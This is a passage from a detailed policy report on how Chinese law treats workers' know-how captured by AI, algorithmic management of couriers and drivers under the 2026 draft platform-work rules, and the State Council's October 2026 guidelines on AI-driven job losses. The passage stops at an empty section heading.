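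Even a worker's rights over her own voice are hard to enforce. Luo and colleagues describe a former video editor, under the pseudonym Li Yao, who learned from old colleagues that her former employer's advertisements were still using a clone of her voice nearly a year after she resigned. She spends her evenings scrolling through short videos for more of these advertisements to report, but new versions quickly replace those that the platforms delete. An employee whose chats have gone into an internal skill pack would have no advertisements to search. Yu said that companies rarely admit to using a particular person's data, and that former employees have lost access to the systems where they might find proof.

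### The employers' case, and proposals for payment

Employers have a reasonable claim to much of what goes into a skill pack. They paid for the working hours, supplied the customers and systems, and bore the cost of the mistakes their staff learned from. Companies have long asked experienced people to write manuals and train their successors, and they suffer when someone leaves without doing so. In the Beijing handover case, Li Kun advised companies to collect customer information and project files promptly in systems they control, so that they don't depend on individuals. The advice is sensible, and a company that follows it will also have most of the material it needs for a digital avatar.

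A manual still needs a person to read it and do the work, but an agent with a skill pack may not need one. Wang argues for sharing the income with workers, through what Luo and colleagues call "data dividends", because each time AI copies a worker's skills, the company's data becomes more valuable while the worker may become less employable.

In an interview with China Youth Daily, Chen Bing, a law professor at Nankai University, suggested dividing employees' know-how into two kinds. Under his proposal, a company could use what employees develop mainly through its platform and their core duties, much as it uses other work results. It would need consent and have to pay reasonable compensation to use what reflects an employee's personal qualities and creativity. The two kinds are hard to separate. A good negotiator's technique, for example, usually comes from both personality and years of practice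 at the company's expense.

The value is even harder to divide when an AI pools several workers' experience. A deputy general manager at a construction company in Guangzhou told the Wuhan students that a future avatar would more likely combine the experience of several excellent employees in the same job than copy one of them. The manager admitted that it was unclear how to separate the employees' contribution from the company's investment and the value the AI adds.

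Cullen and Li raise a more basic objection to paying people individually. In their model, workers stop withholding knowledge when each owns his or her data, and this is the policy workers prefer. But each worker who sells strengthens the employer's position against the others, so all may end up worse off. Suppose ten insurance clerks know much the same things, and the records of any three are enough to build a good agent. The company can buy from the three who ask for the least, leaving the other seven to compete with the agent and with no buyer for their own records. Since all ten can foresee this, each has a reason to sell early and cheaply. Cullen and Li contrast this with collective data rights, which would let the clerks bargain together before any of them sold.

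## What can workers learn and change about the algorithms that manage them?

Chinese law gives workers some right to an explanation when software makes an important decision about them, but much less power to change the software's rules. Couriers and drivers depend on such software the most and have the weakest rights, because many of them are not legally employees. On 8 October 2026 the human resources ministry published draft rules for them. If the ministry adopts the draft unchanged, platform workers will be able to learn more about the algorithms and complain faster. But the draft does not include the editorial's boldest demand, that algorithm rules should be void unless the company has negotiated them.

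### How the software manages a courier or driver

A food-delivery app chooses a rider for each order, sets the fee and the deadline, and plans the route. Afterwards it may deduct points or money. The ministry's draft platform-work measures define a platform's algorithm as the rules and instructions it uses to dispatch, supervise, evaluate and motivate workers automatically. This is broad enough to cover a simple price formula as well as a machine-learning system. Xia Jianghao's *新就业形态中人工智能的法律规制* (2025) lists scheduling, management, voice interaction and customer service among the tasks platforms use AI for.

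Chen Anzhu has delivered food in Fuzhou for eight years. The east and west gates of a university in his area are close together in a straight line, but outsiders may not cross the campus. The app's "best route" goes in through the main gate. Chen told Workers' Daily that he has to ride around the campus, runs out of time and loses points. He needs someone at the platform to correct the map, and a general explanation of how the software sets deadlines would not help him much.

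Lin Yanhong, a ride-hailing driver of seven years, said that a kilometre used to bring in two or three yuan and now may bring in only one or two. Lin blamed "fixed-price" trips, which Lin considers a disguised price cut, and said that dispatching remains opaque. The fall could also have other causes, such as a growing number of drivers. A driver who sees only the final payment cannot tell whether the passenger paid less or the platform kept more.

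The number of orders a driver gets can depend on the standing of the driver's account. Liu Yong, Zhang Ruiqi and Zhou Shaodong (2026), in *新就业形态健康发展视域下平台劳动控制的政治经济学分析*, did fieldwork among ride-hailing and taxi drivers in Beijing, Wuhan, Zibo and Wuhu. They found that ride-hailing drivers commonly "nurse" their accounts (养号), working to keep up the weight the platform gives them. As a result, drivers' income became less closely matched to their effort. Although no contract forbids it, a driver in this position cannot easily take a week off.

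Platforms also decide which hours count as work. After a delivery to a remote place, Chen sometimes goes offline and rides back to an area he knows before accepting more orders, and the app does not count that journey. In the June editorial, Zhang complained that time online waiting for orders does not count either. The human resources ministry had already addressed this on paper in February 2024, when it published guidelines meant to curb excessive hours and opaque platform rules, as Xinhua's *China publishes guidelines to better protect rights of workers in platform economy* (2024) reported.

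Under the guidelines on rest and pay, a working day consists of the time spent on orders plus an allowance for necessary waiting, preparation and physical needs. Time on overlapping orders counts once, so a rider who carries one order from 12:00 to 12:30 and another from 12:10 to 12:50 has worked 50 minutes, not 70. The company is supposed to agree the size of the allowance with the union or worker representatives, so the working day may include much of a rider's waiting time or very little. The guidelines do not mention rides made while logged off, like Chen's.

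Under the same guidelines, companies should stop sending orders for a while once a worker reaches the daily limit. Meituan, a large food-delivery company, logs riders off after 12 hours of accumulated delivery time. Workers' Daily reported in May 2026 that Wan Denghui, a rider who documents his working days on a short-video site, had been cut off this way more than 200 times in a little over a year. Wan said he was less tired now, but that he had worked such hours because he needed the money. A limit on hours does not change the rate per order, which is what makes people want to work for so long.

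Penalties can be just as automatic. Caijing magazine's *困在算法里的8400万劳动者，将迎来权益保障新规* (2026) describes how Li Ming (a pseudonym), a rider in Henan province, arrived at a shop that was open but did not take delivery orders. He cancelled the order, and the platform fined him 50 yuan. It rejected his appeal because his evidence "could not show the merchant's information". The platform could have checked with the shop far more easily than Li could prove what had happened.

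### The points system in Suzhou

Employers use similar systems on ordinary staff. A restaurant company in Suzhou gave each employee 12 "safety points" a year, and its software started a resignation procedure when the balance fell below zero. In February 2025 a food runner lost 12 points because tofu skin in his area had passed its expiry date. The system sent him a resignation form, which the company withdrew as a matter of "humane management". In May he lost four more points for not following the handwashing procedure, which took his balance to minus 3.2. The system sent a second form, and the company withdrew that too. At the end of June the system sent a third form, although his balance had not changed, and the company ended his contract.

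The arbitrators found the dismissal unlawful, and the company sued. The Gusu District People's Court also ruled for the food runner. It held that an automated scoring system is only a management tool and cannot replace the employer's legal duty to check the facts and hear the employee's side. Workers' Daily reported that the company had to pay just over 27,000 yuan. An employer that lawfully dismisses someone for seriously breaking its rules owes no severance, so the company would have paid nothing if it had won on that ground.

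The company dismissed the food runner without having a person investigate and listen first. Secrecy does not seem to have been the problem, because the thresholds and deductions were definite and the food runner had received two earlier warnings. The court did not ban points systems, and an employer could probably satisfy it by having a manager investigate and listen before anyone loses a job. But the court relied on duties that an employer owes to its employees. A courier whose account the software closes may have no employment contract, and therefore no dismissal to challenge.

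### Which rules already apply to algorithms?

Article 4 of the 2007 Labour Contract Law is the oldest of them. An employer that makes or changes rules on matters such as pay, hours, rest, discipline or work quotas must first discuss them with the staff congress or all the staff. It must then settle them through consultation with the union or staff representatives, and publish the result. The article does not mention software, but a program that sets quotas or deducts points does the same job as a written rule book. The labour law scholar Shen Jianfeng told Caijing that rules expressed in words and rules expressed in code are both in essence management measures.

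Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law requires companies that make automated decisions about individuals to keep the process transparent and the results fair. If a decision has a major effect on someone's rights, that person can demand an explanation and can refuse the decision if software alone made it. An account ban that takes away a courier's income should count as a major effect. A single 50-yuan fine might not, although a long series of small deductions can cost a courier just as much.

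The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft rules on recommendation algorithms in August 2021, and the final version took effect in March 2022. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2021) is a translation of the draft. The rules deal mostly with news feeds and shopping apps, but Article 20 requires companies that schedule work by algorithm to protect workers' pay and rest, and to improve how they distribute orders, calculate pay and hours, and apply rewards and penalties. Article 16 requires them to publish the algorithm's basic principles, purpose and main operating mechanism. A platform can comply by publishing a general description that would not let a driver work out why a particular trip paid 14 yuan.

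The ACFTU and three other bodies issued the *Guidelines on Consultation over Platform Labour Rules and Algorithms (Trial)* in March 2026, only about three months before Zhang asked the authorities to carry them out. The guidelines list five main subjects for talks: the distribution of orders, income and commission, working hours and rest, time estimates and routes, and assessment and penalties. Chen's and Lin's complaints both fall within this list.

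The workers must have at least five representatives, according to Legal Daily's *拟推动18家重点平台召开协商会议* (2026). The platform's own union, guided by a higher union, chooses them from people who volunteer or whom local unions recommend. The union gives preference to those who have worked steadily for a long time. These workers know the app well, but they have also managed to tolerate it, and a rider who quit after three months of penalties might have more complaints.

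The company has to send managers who can change the software, such as the head of algorithm development. An ACFTU official told People's Daily that the company must write the outcome into its rules and build it into the algorithm. Xinhua's *超2500万人受益！平台劳动规则变了* (2026) reported that by 10 November, 18 large platforms had signed agreements covering more than 25 million workers. But the guidelines are a trial document and, like other guidelines, do not give a rider a claim in court.

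The Party and central government are also putting political pressure on the platforms. In April 2026 Xinhua (2026) published opinions on "new employment groups", dated 29 October 2025, that the Party's Central Committee and the State Council had approved. Platforms are to consult worker representatives, submit their algorithms for review and curb excessive commissions, according to Bloomberg's *China formalises labour rules for gig workers on online platforms* (2026), and labour practices should be broadly standardised by 2027. A few cities have added their own rules. In October 2025 Shenzhen's legislature decided that the city's internet regulators must guide and supervise platforms when the platforms write or revise algorithm rules.

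### Workers who are managed but not employed

The strongest of these rights belong to employees. Since 2021, Chinese policy has divided platform workers into three groups, and a notice by the Chongqing human resources bureau (2021) shows how a local government applied the division. People who meet the test for an employment relationship should get a labour contract. People who do not fully meet the test but are still managed by a company should get a written agreement on their basic rights. People who run their own business through a platform come under ordinary civil law.

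The middle group causes the difficulty. Article 4 of the Labour Contract Law is about an employer and its workers, so a platform can argue that it has no duty to consult a courier who is not its employee. The other rules do not depend on employment:

| Rule | What workers can get from it | Does it cover people who are not employees? |
|---|---|---|
| Labour Contract Law, Article 4 | Consultation before a company rule takes effect | Probably not |
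| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | An explanation of an important automated decision, and the right to refuse one made by software alone | Yes |
| Recommendation-algorithm rules of 2022 | A published outline of how the algorithm works | Yes |
| Consultation guidelines of 2026 | Talks on five subjects through representatives | Yes, but a court cannot enforce them directly |

A worker who is not an employee can therefore claim an explanation of the algorithm but has no enforceable right to a say in it. Platforms have a strong reason to keep workers from becoming employees. In one Supreme People's Court guiding case, a rider had to look into a camera during registration and say "I want to become a self-employed business". The rider then signed a contract with an outsourcing firm that described the two as independent parties. After the rider was injured, arbitrators rejected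 the claim that an employment relationship existed. The courts later found that registering as a business did not rule out such a relationship if the company in fact controlled the work, Southern Metropolis Daily reported.

Some scholars think that software is itself a reason to treat more people as employees. Tian Silu (2022), in *技术从属性下雇主的算法权力与法律规制*, argues that labour law has neglected workers' dependence on technology. Lawyers usually look for personal, economic or organisational dependence on an employer, and a courier who can log on at any time may seem independent by those measures. Tian thinks algorithms have given companies more effective control over this apparently free work, and that the law should limit that power. The argument fits Chen's case well, because nobody orders him to start at nine, but the app decides his route and how many minutes he has.

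### What would the draft measures change?

The ministry's draft has 54 articles and is separate from the October guidelines on AI and employment, which became public two weeks later. *Draft steps to better protect gig workers* (China Daily, 2026) reports that seven government departments wrote the draft, including the ministries of transport and culture. *China Unveils First Nationwide Labor Rules to Protect Gig Economy Workers* (Tang, 2026) notes that it would be China's first ministerial regulation devoted to the rights of workers in new forms of employment.

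The draft's main advance is that it would be binding. Ban Xiaohui, the Wuhan University law professor whose proposals the editorial adopted, told Southern Metropolis Daily that the draft would turn policies already tested in practice into a rule with more force than the earlier guidelines. But a ministry rule must be based on a higher-ranking legal text, and Article 1 of the draft cites only "relevant legal provisions". A platform could therefore dispute that any such provision obliges it to consult people it does not employ.

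#### Who is covered

The draft covers people who earn money through an internet platform by working under its rules and instructions, including couriers, ride-hailing and freight drivers, and livestreamers. Xinhua's *China proposes new labor protections for gig workers* (2026) puts the number of workers in new forms of employment at about 84 million, based on an ACFTU survey published in 2023, so the figure may now be too low. The draft excludes people who use a platform to run their own business. It also excludes employees like the Suzhou food runner, because no platform organises their work.

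The draft keeps the three groups. Under it, arbitrators deciding whether a worker is an employee should consider how freely the worker can choose hours and workload, how closely the company controls the work, whether the worker must follow its rules, how continuous the work is, and whether the worker can set or change the price. Companies may not push people to register as businesses or use layers of subcontractors to escape responsibility. They must give workers they manage but do not employ a written agreement with 11 required items, according to Yicai.

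#### Pay and rest

Pay for "normal work" must not fall below the local minimum wage, after taking into account the reasonable cost of equipment that workers provide themselves, such as a scooter or car. Companies must pay at least once a month, give an itemised statement and charge no fee for withdrawals. But the article on minimum pay does not specify which hours to divide the money by. If a rider is online for ten hours, spends six of them on orders and earns 180 yuan after costs, the hourly rate is 30 yuan if only time on orders counts and 18 yuan if waiting time counts too. With a local minimum of 22 yuan, the platform would comply only if waiting time were excluded.

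Companies would have to set and publish reasonable daily and weekly limits on working time, reasonable deadlines, and a cap on how many orders a worker carries at once. They would have to allow a suitable rest after four hours of continuous work and pay more on public holidays, and they could not use targets or bonuses to induce people to overwork. The articles on hours and rest do not set a maximum number of hours or a minimum length for the break, so Meituan's 12-hour limit could probably stay.

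#### Fines, bans and complaints

The draft forbids companies to "abuse" fines, downgrades and account bans, but sets no limit on any of them. A person would have to review the facts before a company stops sending a worker orders, bans an account or demands a large sum in compensation. The only exception is a serious emergency that affects public safety or the public interest, when a person would have to check the decision promptly afterwards, Southern Metropolis Daily reported. The review requirement would extend the reasoning of the Suzhou judgment to people who are not employees.

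Li Ming's fine of 50 yuan would hardly count as large, so software could still impose it. But workers who object to their pay, hours, assessment or a ban would get an answer from a person within 48 hours. The company would have to investigate the objection and correct the decision if the worker is right. This would help Li more than the rule on human review, because the platform could no longer reject his appeal without trying to find out whether the shop took delivery orders.

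#### Duties concerning algorithms

The draft treats algorithms as one form of "labour rules", alongside written regulations and standard contract terms. They include rules on joining and leaving the platform, distributing orders, calculating pay and commission, working time, assessment, and appeals. Before a company adopts or revises a rule, it must invite comments from workers, listen to the union or worker representatives, and tell them which suggestions it accepted. It must then publish the rule at least seven days before it takes effect.

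This would give Lin a week's warning of a new price formula or a higher commission, but it might not cover a gradual fall in pay. If fares follow supply and demand under the published formula, the software can offer one yuan a kilometre instead of two without anyone changing a rule.

The draft also turns a slogan of Chinese platform policy, "algorithms should take the middle" (算法取中), into a legal duty. A company may not base its general standards on clearly abnormal data or on data from people who broke the rules. If a few riders finish a route in 15 minutes by running red lights and most take 25, the software should not give everybody only 15 minutes. The company must also consider working conditions, which should include a closed campus, and differences between workers. Government departments may review whether an algorithm is reasonable and order changes.

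Outsourcing firms that supply workers to platforms must object if they notice that a platform's rule is unreasonable and may harm workers. A firm that carries out the rule anyway shares liability for the damage, while one that objected can reduce its share, Shen told Legal Daily. Small firms that depend on one platform for all their business may prefer to put a mild objection on record and keep applying the rule.

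#### Penalties

The penalties are the weakest part of the draft. It lists the breaches for which companies are liable, including those of the articles on pay, safety, record-keeping, labour rules and algorithms, but leaves the consequences to existing law. Sixth Tone's *China Drafts Landmark Gig Worker Labor Rights Rules* (2026) gives the examples of back pay, overtime and topping up earnings that fall below the minimum wage. According to Shen, authorities can order a company to correct a breach by a deadline, and workers can claim civil damages. These remedies work when a worker has lost a definite sum, but they are less useful against a vague explanation of an algorithm, because it is hard to say how much money a driver lost by not understanding it.

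### The editorial's three demands

The draft comes closest to the editorial where it would require companies to explain to workers the basic principles, influencing factors, purpose and main operating mechanism of any algorithm that affects workers' rights. The wording is almost the same as in the 2022 rules, except that the draft adds the influencing factors and specifies that companies must give the explanation to workers. Zhang wanted the explanation to be in plain language, but the article does not require this. Companies would also not have to reveal how much weight each factor carries, so a driver could learn that ratings, distance and hours online affect dispatching and still not know whether it is worth working until midnight.

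Zhang also wanted to increase the employer's burden of proof "moderately". The Supreme People's Court's 2020 interpretation on labour disputes already requires an employer that dismisses an employee or cuts their pay to justify the decision. Platform workers outside an employment relationship cannot rely on that rule. Hong Guibin, the Shanghai labour lawyer, told Caijing that they also struggle to collect evidence, because the platform freezes their accounts when they leave and they often sign electronic agreements without reading them closely.

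The draft's article on records would make evidence easier to get, though it does not shift the burden of proof. Companies would have to keep accurate records of each person's work, let workers view and download them in full, and store them for at least two years after the person leaves. Workers could also take disputes over pay, safety and injury benefits to labour arbitration, and name both the platform and its outsourcing firm in a case. With these records, Chen could show how long each trip took and how many points he lost. He would still lack the calculation that produced the deadline, which is the kind of evidence Zhang complained that workers cannot obtain.

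The demand to make unnegotiated rules void has the least support in the draft. A company must invite and consider comments, but it can reject every one as long as it reports doing so. The article on making rules does not invalidate a rule if the company skipped the procedure, and the ministry's summary of the penalties does not include invalidity either. Workers and unions may ask for changes once a rule is in use, but the company again decides whether to make them.

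Employees are better off here too. The 2020 interpretation lets a court rely on company rules if they are lawful, the employer made them through the procedure in Article 4, and the staff know about them. An employer that skipped the procedure therefore risks losing a case that depends on those rules. The simplest way to meet Zhang's demand would be to extend this principle to platforms and their algorithms. The Supreme People's Court is better placed to do that than the human resources ministry, and has already begun. Since January 2026 courts have had a separate category for disputes over new forms of employment, so a courier no longer has to present every claim as an employment case.

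### Objections, and the state of the draft

Most of the scholars whom Chinese newspapers interviewed welcomed the draft, and their main criticism was that it is too general. Some told Southern Metropolis Daily that dispatching and assessment should account for road closures, suspended ferries and the distance people actually travel. They also wanted precise standards for refusing an order without penalty, for correcting a wrong distance, and for delays that are not the worker's fault. Chen's detour around the campus is the sort of case they had in mind. Without such standards, he and the platform could argue about whether a closed gate is one of the "environmental conditions" that the draft mentions.

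Shen, who is also a part-time vice-chair of Beijing's trade union federation, defended the lack of detail. He told Caijing that the government is giving workers tools (transparency, explanation and consultation) that should lead companies to improve their algorithms, rather than trying to define good and bad algorithms itself. He added that regulators must also consider the effect on companies' ability to innovate. This approach makes practical sense because platforms change their software far more often than ministries revise their rules. But transparency and consultation improve an algorithm only if the company has a reason to respond to workers' concerns, and companies would have a fairly weak reason to do so under the draft.

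Enforcement is also in doubt. The internet regulator would lead the supervision of algorithms, while labour, transport, market and postal authorities would keep their own responsibilities. Hong expects this division to test the regulators' abilities, especially because platforms operate across regions. A city labour inspector can check a payslip but would need specialist help to judge whether a dispatch system used abnormal data.

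No platform appears to have published an objection to the draft, but China Youth Daily reports that the ministry had been consulting platforms, business associations, the ACFTU and workers' representatives since 2025. The concern about innovation has mostly come from scholars. Huang Kun of the Chinese Academy of Labour and Social Security told the newspaper that the draft avoids holding back technology because it regulates algorithms only where they affect matters such as pay, privacy and the right to appeal.

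Public comment on the draft closed on 8 November 2026. As of early December the ministry does not appear to have issued a final version, so the draft does not yet bind platforms. The Party and the State Council want labour practices on platforms broadly standardised by 2027, which gives the ministry a reason to finalise the draft soon.

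## What has the government done about AI that replaces workers?

The Chinese government has relied mainly on persuasion. By late May 2026 officials had reportedly told technology companies not to dismiss people as they adopted AI. In June the State Council published a five-year employment plan, and in October its General Office told ministries and local governments to assess the effect of some AI projects on jobs. None of these steps introduced a new penalty for companies that replace staff. The steps are consistent with the argument, made by unnamed scholars in the June editorial, that the market alone should not decide whether companies adopt AI that only saves labour.

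### Should the market decide?

A company that replaces people with AI keeps the savings but does not bear all the costs. Wang Yan and Wu Yijun (2026), in *AI时代如何避免收益和风险的不均*, argue that cutting labour can make sense for one company, but employment across the economy may suffer if many companies do it at once. Dismissed workers spend less, so other businesses lose customers. Pensions depend on contributions from wages, so the pension system may run short if profits grow faster than payrolls. A company can also stop hiring beginners and recruit workers trained elsewhere, but only while some employers still train beginners.

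Wang and Wu, of Boston University's Global Development Policy Center, already see signs of imbalance in China, with production growing faster than household spending. In August 2026, value added in high-tech manufacturing was 16.7% higher than a year earlier, while retail sales were only 0.4% higher. The figures do not show that AI caused this imbalance.

The case for intervention is strongest when AI saves a company very little. Suppose a clerk costs a company 100,000 yuan a year and software can do the same work for 95,000, saving the company 5,000 yuan a year. If the clerk then spends six months looking for another job, the economy loses about 50,000 yuan of work, and the company's savings would take ten years to make up for that. If the software cost 20,000 yuan a year, the savings would make up for the loss in less than eight months.

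Cai Fang, a prominent labour economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued in *引领人工智能创造更多更高质量就业* (2025) that using less labour is not the only way to raise productivity. Cai wanted law and policy to steer AI developers away from making it their goal to replace workers. Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) quotes a similar view from Wei Qijia, a researcher at the National Information Center, part of China's main economic planning agency. Wei suggested regulating unnecessary job displacement that brings no corresponding benefit to society.

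The scholars in the editorial used a different test. They warned about AI that saves labour without improving quality or helping the environment. This test would not single out the wasteful cases, because both programs in the example meet it, even though the cheaper one would soon benefit the economy as a whole.

Some projects that remove many jobs would also pass the test. In July 2026 Workers' Daily described an automated terminal at the port of Tianjin that operates without drivers. Cheng Weidong, a celebrated truck driver, has been teaching robots there to do the driving. The terminal does more than save labour, because it is "zero-carbon" and Cheng no longer has to work outdoors in all weathers.

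Office work is even harder to classify. Hu Yifan, a programmer at an internet company in Shenzhen, told the newspaper that his project team had shrunk from eight people to three. Product managers now also design the user interface, and Hu spends more than 10,000 yuan a month on computing power for AI tools. The company could truthfully say that it adopted AI both to save on wages and to improve how it makes software, so an official would struggle to decide between the two.

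Another objection is that the government's emphasis on protecting jobs puts Chinese companies at a disadvantage to Western ones such as Meta and Oracle, which are making large cuts. Ka Sing Chan argued this in *China's job-first policy risks blunting AI gains*, a Reuters Breakingviews column of 17 June 2026. The column's main example is JD.com, an online retailer with 900,000 workers. Its founder, Richard Liu, boasted in 2025 that robots had replaced 90% of the people at a sorting centre in Beijing, but recently promised to do everything possible to protect the workforce from automation. JD.com's revenue per employee has fallen steadily since 2021.

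JD.com's workforce more than doubled in five years, so its revenue per employee may have fallen more because of whom it hired than because it was reluctant to dismiss people. The column also says that Alibaba, another internet giant, has been reducing its staff through gradual cuts and attrition, which suggests that the government's pressure has not stopped companies from shrinking their workforces.

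China's ageing population is a longer-term reason not to discourage automation. Chan and Fu reported that by 2050 the country will have fewer than two working-age adults for each retired person, compared with more than 2.5 in the United States. But the resulting labour shortages may appear in occupations such as elderly care, which a language model cannot take over.

These objections are strongest against a system in which officials approve or reject particular uses of AI, and much weaker against retraining and unemployment benefits, which help people regardless of why their employer adopted the technology.

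### Warnings and plans before October

The leadership was worried about AI and jobs well before the editorial. In 2025 the country's largest employers told a vice-premier what AI might do to their workforces, which left the vice-premier "shaken", according to a Wall Street Journal report that Semafor's *China tries to balances AI push with job displacement fears* summarised. The State Council called for stronger assessment of employment risks in its AI Plus policy of August 2025 (Geopolitechs, *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI*). The human resources ministry promised a document on AI and employment at a news conference on 27 January 2026 (Li Lei, 2026, *New policies seek to boost employment*).

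Officials and state media then tried to influence employers directly. In March, Xinhua warned in a commentary that companies that "equate AI with 'reducing staff'" might lower their costs for a while but would lose talent and their employees' trust. The New York Times' *China wants AI to flourish, but not at the expense of jobs* (2026) quoted the commentary as an example of the government's approach.

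The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 May that the human resources ministry had told employers, especially technology companies with young workforces, not to fire people as they adopted AI. Its sources were unnamed, and the exact wording and the number of companies involved are unclear. A private warning gives a dismissed worker nothing to cite in arbitration. It may still influence a large company that needs licences and good relations with officials, but such a company could respond by making its layoffs smaller and less visible, as several workers described to Reuters.

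On 17 June, six days after the editorial, the State Council published its plan for an "employment-first strategy" from 2026 to 2030. The government will try to stabilise jobs in light manufacturing, textiles, foreign trade and construction, and expand them in services such as elderly care, childcare, tourism and catering, according to *China Unveils Five-Year Employment Plan To Stabilize Jobs And Adapt To AI* (Zhang and Woo, 2026). Cai has similarly recommended focusing on services. Services can employ many people because each worker produces relatively little and people buy a lot more services as prices fall or incomes rise.

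In the opening section of the plan, the State Council treats avoiding large-scale unemployment as a bottom line. It also promises to get at least one person into work in every household where nobody has a job. *China to streamline its employment structure* (Zou, 2026) lists more harmonious labour relations among the other aims. These are goals for the government, and a company does not break the plan by dismissing staff. *China unveils ‘employment-first’ plan that includes developing new AI-related jobs* (Huang) called the plan the latest in a flurry of interventions in the job market, including a broader action plan on employment.

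The editorial can hardly have prompted the plan, because the State Council could not have prepared a five-year strategy in six days. It also did not start the work on the October guidelines, since the ministry had already promised in January to issue a document on the subject. Zhang Weijie, who wrote the editorial, may have influenced some of the guidelines' wording, but they omit most of the editorial's specific demands.

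### The October guidelines

The General Office of the State Council signed the guidelines on 16 October 2026 and published them a week later. Their title translates roughly as "Opinions on Adapting to the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technology and Helping to Build an Employment-Friendly Mode of Development". The June plan already contained the phrase about employment-friendly development. The guidelines set 18 tasks in six areas: creating jobs, adopting AI in ways that protect employment, training, employment services, workers' rights and social security, and monitoring.

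The General Office addressed the guidelines to provincial governments, ministries and other central agencies, so they do not by themselves give employers new legal duties. The human resources and economic planning authorities at each level coordinate the work. The table shows what this means for the measures that matter most to workers:

| Measure | Does it bind employers? | Who carries it out? | What happens on breach? |
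|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing the risk to jobs | No general duty to assess | The authorities reviewing the project, with other departments | No penalty stated |
| Controlling the pace of AI in labour-intensive industries | No | Local governments and ministries | No penalty stated |
| Advance notice and help with a new job | No, companies receive encouragement only | Employers | Nothing, unless the company also breaks the Labour Contract Law |
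| Retraining and job-search help | No | Local governments | No penalty stated |
| Unemployment benefits | No new duty | Social insurance authorities | Existing social insurance law applies |
| Preventing abuse of AI in recruitment and management | Yes, through existing laws | The regulators responsible for those laws | Existing penalties apply |

#### Creating jobs

The first four tasks are about new work in AI. Eastern regions are to concentrate on the core industry, while central and western regions label data and make smart devices. Small companies should get cheap, simple AI tools and equal access to data and algorithms. State investment funds are to support AI businesses on market terms, and eligible companies can get special loans to preserve and expand employment. The ministries are to develop new occupations such as AI trainer, for which Cheng and 23 colleagues at the port hold certificates.

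AI could take over some of these jobs, such as data labelling, as it did Zhou's checking job in the Hangzhou case. A poor region that builds its employment policy on data labelling could then need a new policy within a few years.

Under the fifth task, which is part of the second area, officials are to look for jobs in which people work alongside AI in factories and farming, and to expand services, including new kinds of leisure and personalised consumption. This is close to what Cai and other economists mean by steering AI towards helping workers, but the General Office did not say how a company would show that its system helps workers rather than replaces them.

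#### Assessing the risk to jobs

The seventh task, probably the most significant for employers, covers AI projects in fields where the government controls who may enter the market. If a project could do fairly large harm to employment, officials must assess the risk to jobs while reviewing it. *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses* (Zhang and Fan, 2026) describes this as assessing job risks before approving high-impact projects.

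Robotaxis are a likely example, since they could replace many drivers and companies need official permission to operate them. A company that replaces its call centre with a chatbot normally needs no permission. Such projects fall under "other fields", in which officials are to carry out assessments "in light of actual conditions" (结合实际). This wording lets local governments decide whether to do any.

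The General Office also did not specify who writes the assessment, how many lost jobs count as a large blow, or whether the public may read the result. It did not tell officials to reject a project with a poor assessment, but they must arrange help for people who will need new jobs. The procedure therefore looks more like a way to prepare for layoffs than to prevent them.

#### Controlling the pace

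Under the sixth task, officials should first promote AI where labour is short or the work is dangerous. In labour-intensive industries, they should manage its scope, intensity and pace "steadily and prudently" and limit the effect on workers as far as possible. This is the part of the guidelines closest to the scholars' view that the market should not decide alone.

The General Office's policy will be hard to apply to private companies. It did not list the industries or set any limits, and it gave officials no new power to stop a clothing factory from automating. Local governments can influence state-owned companies and choose which projects to subsidise, but they also have targets for spreading AI, such as Chongqing's 70% for 2026. Cities have no comparable target for preserving jobs, so officials who have to choose between the two goals may well favour the one their superiors can measure.

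#### Advance notice

The sixth task also includes the idea of an "unemployment buffer period" (失业缓冲期). Companies that introduce AI on a large scale should tell affected workers in advance and help them move to other jobs. The guidelines only "encourage" companies to explore this, and do not specify how long the period should last, whether workers would stay on full pay, or who would pay for it.

The Labour Contract Law's requirement of 30 days' warning before an economic layoff does not cover smaller cuts, such as a company with 500 employees replacing 15 customer-service staff. If the company had lawful grounds for dismissal under Article 40, it could pay each of them a month's wages instead of giving notice. A buffer period of several months would give them time to retrain while they still had an income, but they have no legal claim to one if their employer ignores the idea.

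#### Retraining and social insurance

The eighth and ninth tasks are about skills. Universities and vocational schools are to add AI courses, including short "micro-majors". Local governments are to offer training designed around specific projects and orders from employers, and to encourage recent graduates, migrant workers and the unemployed to take part. For people who lose work to AI, the twelfth task adds career guidance, help finding a job and support for starting a business.

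The General Office promised this help "according to regulations" and to "eligible" people, which suggests that it was mainly directing existing programmes to a new group. It also told the authorities to pay unemployment benefits in full and on time to insured people. A graduate who has never had a job has paid no contributions and would get no benefit. The fourteenth task includes encouraging flexible workers to join the pension scheme for urban employees and expanding trials of injury cover for platform workers, but neither measure replaces the income of a courier who can no longer find orders.

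Two further tasks require officials to use AI in employment services to match people with the policies they qualify for, improve job platforms and help handle labour disputes.

#### Workers' rights and pay

The thirteenth task in the guidelines covers workers' rights. Officials are to study how to protect people who work alongside AI, to improve consultation over their rights, and to make sure companies follow existing law on pay, rest and safety. They must also act against discrimination, fake job advertisements, and violations of privacy or rest time caused by the misuse of algorithms. This part of the guidelines has the clearest consequences for employers, but the penalties come from other laws.

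The guidelines do not mention unions, employees' consent to digital avatars or the ownership of their know-how. They do not raise the threshold for dismissing someone whose work AI has taken over, increase the employer's burden of proof or void algorithm rules that were not negotiated. Some of these changes were outside the General Office's power, but it asked for more research when it could have told the ministries to prepare such rules.

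The fifteenth task is about income distribution, which Zhang Weijie raised in the editorial's last paragraph. Most of it concerns better pay for AI specialists and skilled workers. It also includes encouraging companies to invest in open-source and public-interest AI, so that more people can use the technology to increase the value of their work. An experienced clerk whose job disappears would gain little from either measure.

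#### Monitoring

The last three tasks could be the most useful. Agencies are to share data on AI and employment, build early-warning models for regions and industries, and carry out a special survey of how far AI has spread and which jobs it has created or replaced. Officials need these figures to tell whether their policy is working. Agencies are also to add AI to the existing system for dealing with large-scale unemployment and draw up emergency plans.

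Early-warning models will work only if companies report what they are doing, but the guidelines add no new duty to report quiet layoffs or negotiated exits. The survey could collect this information if it covers workers as well as companies.

### Reactions and local implementation

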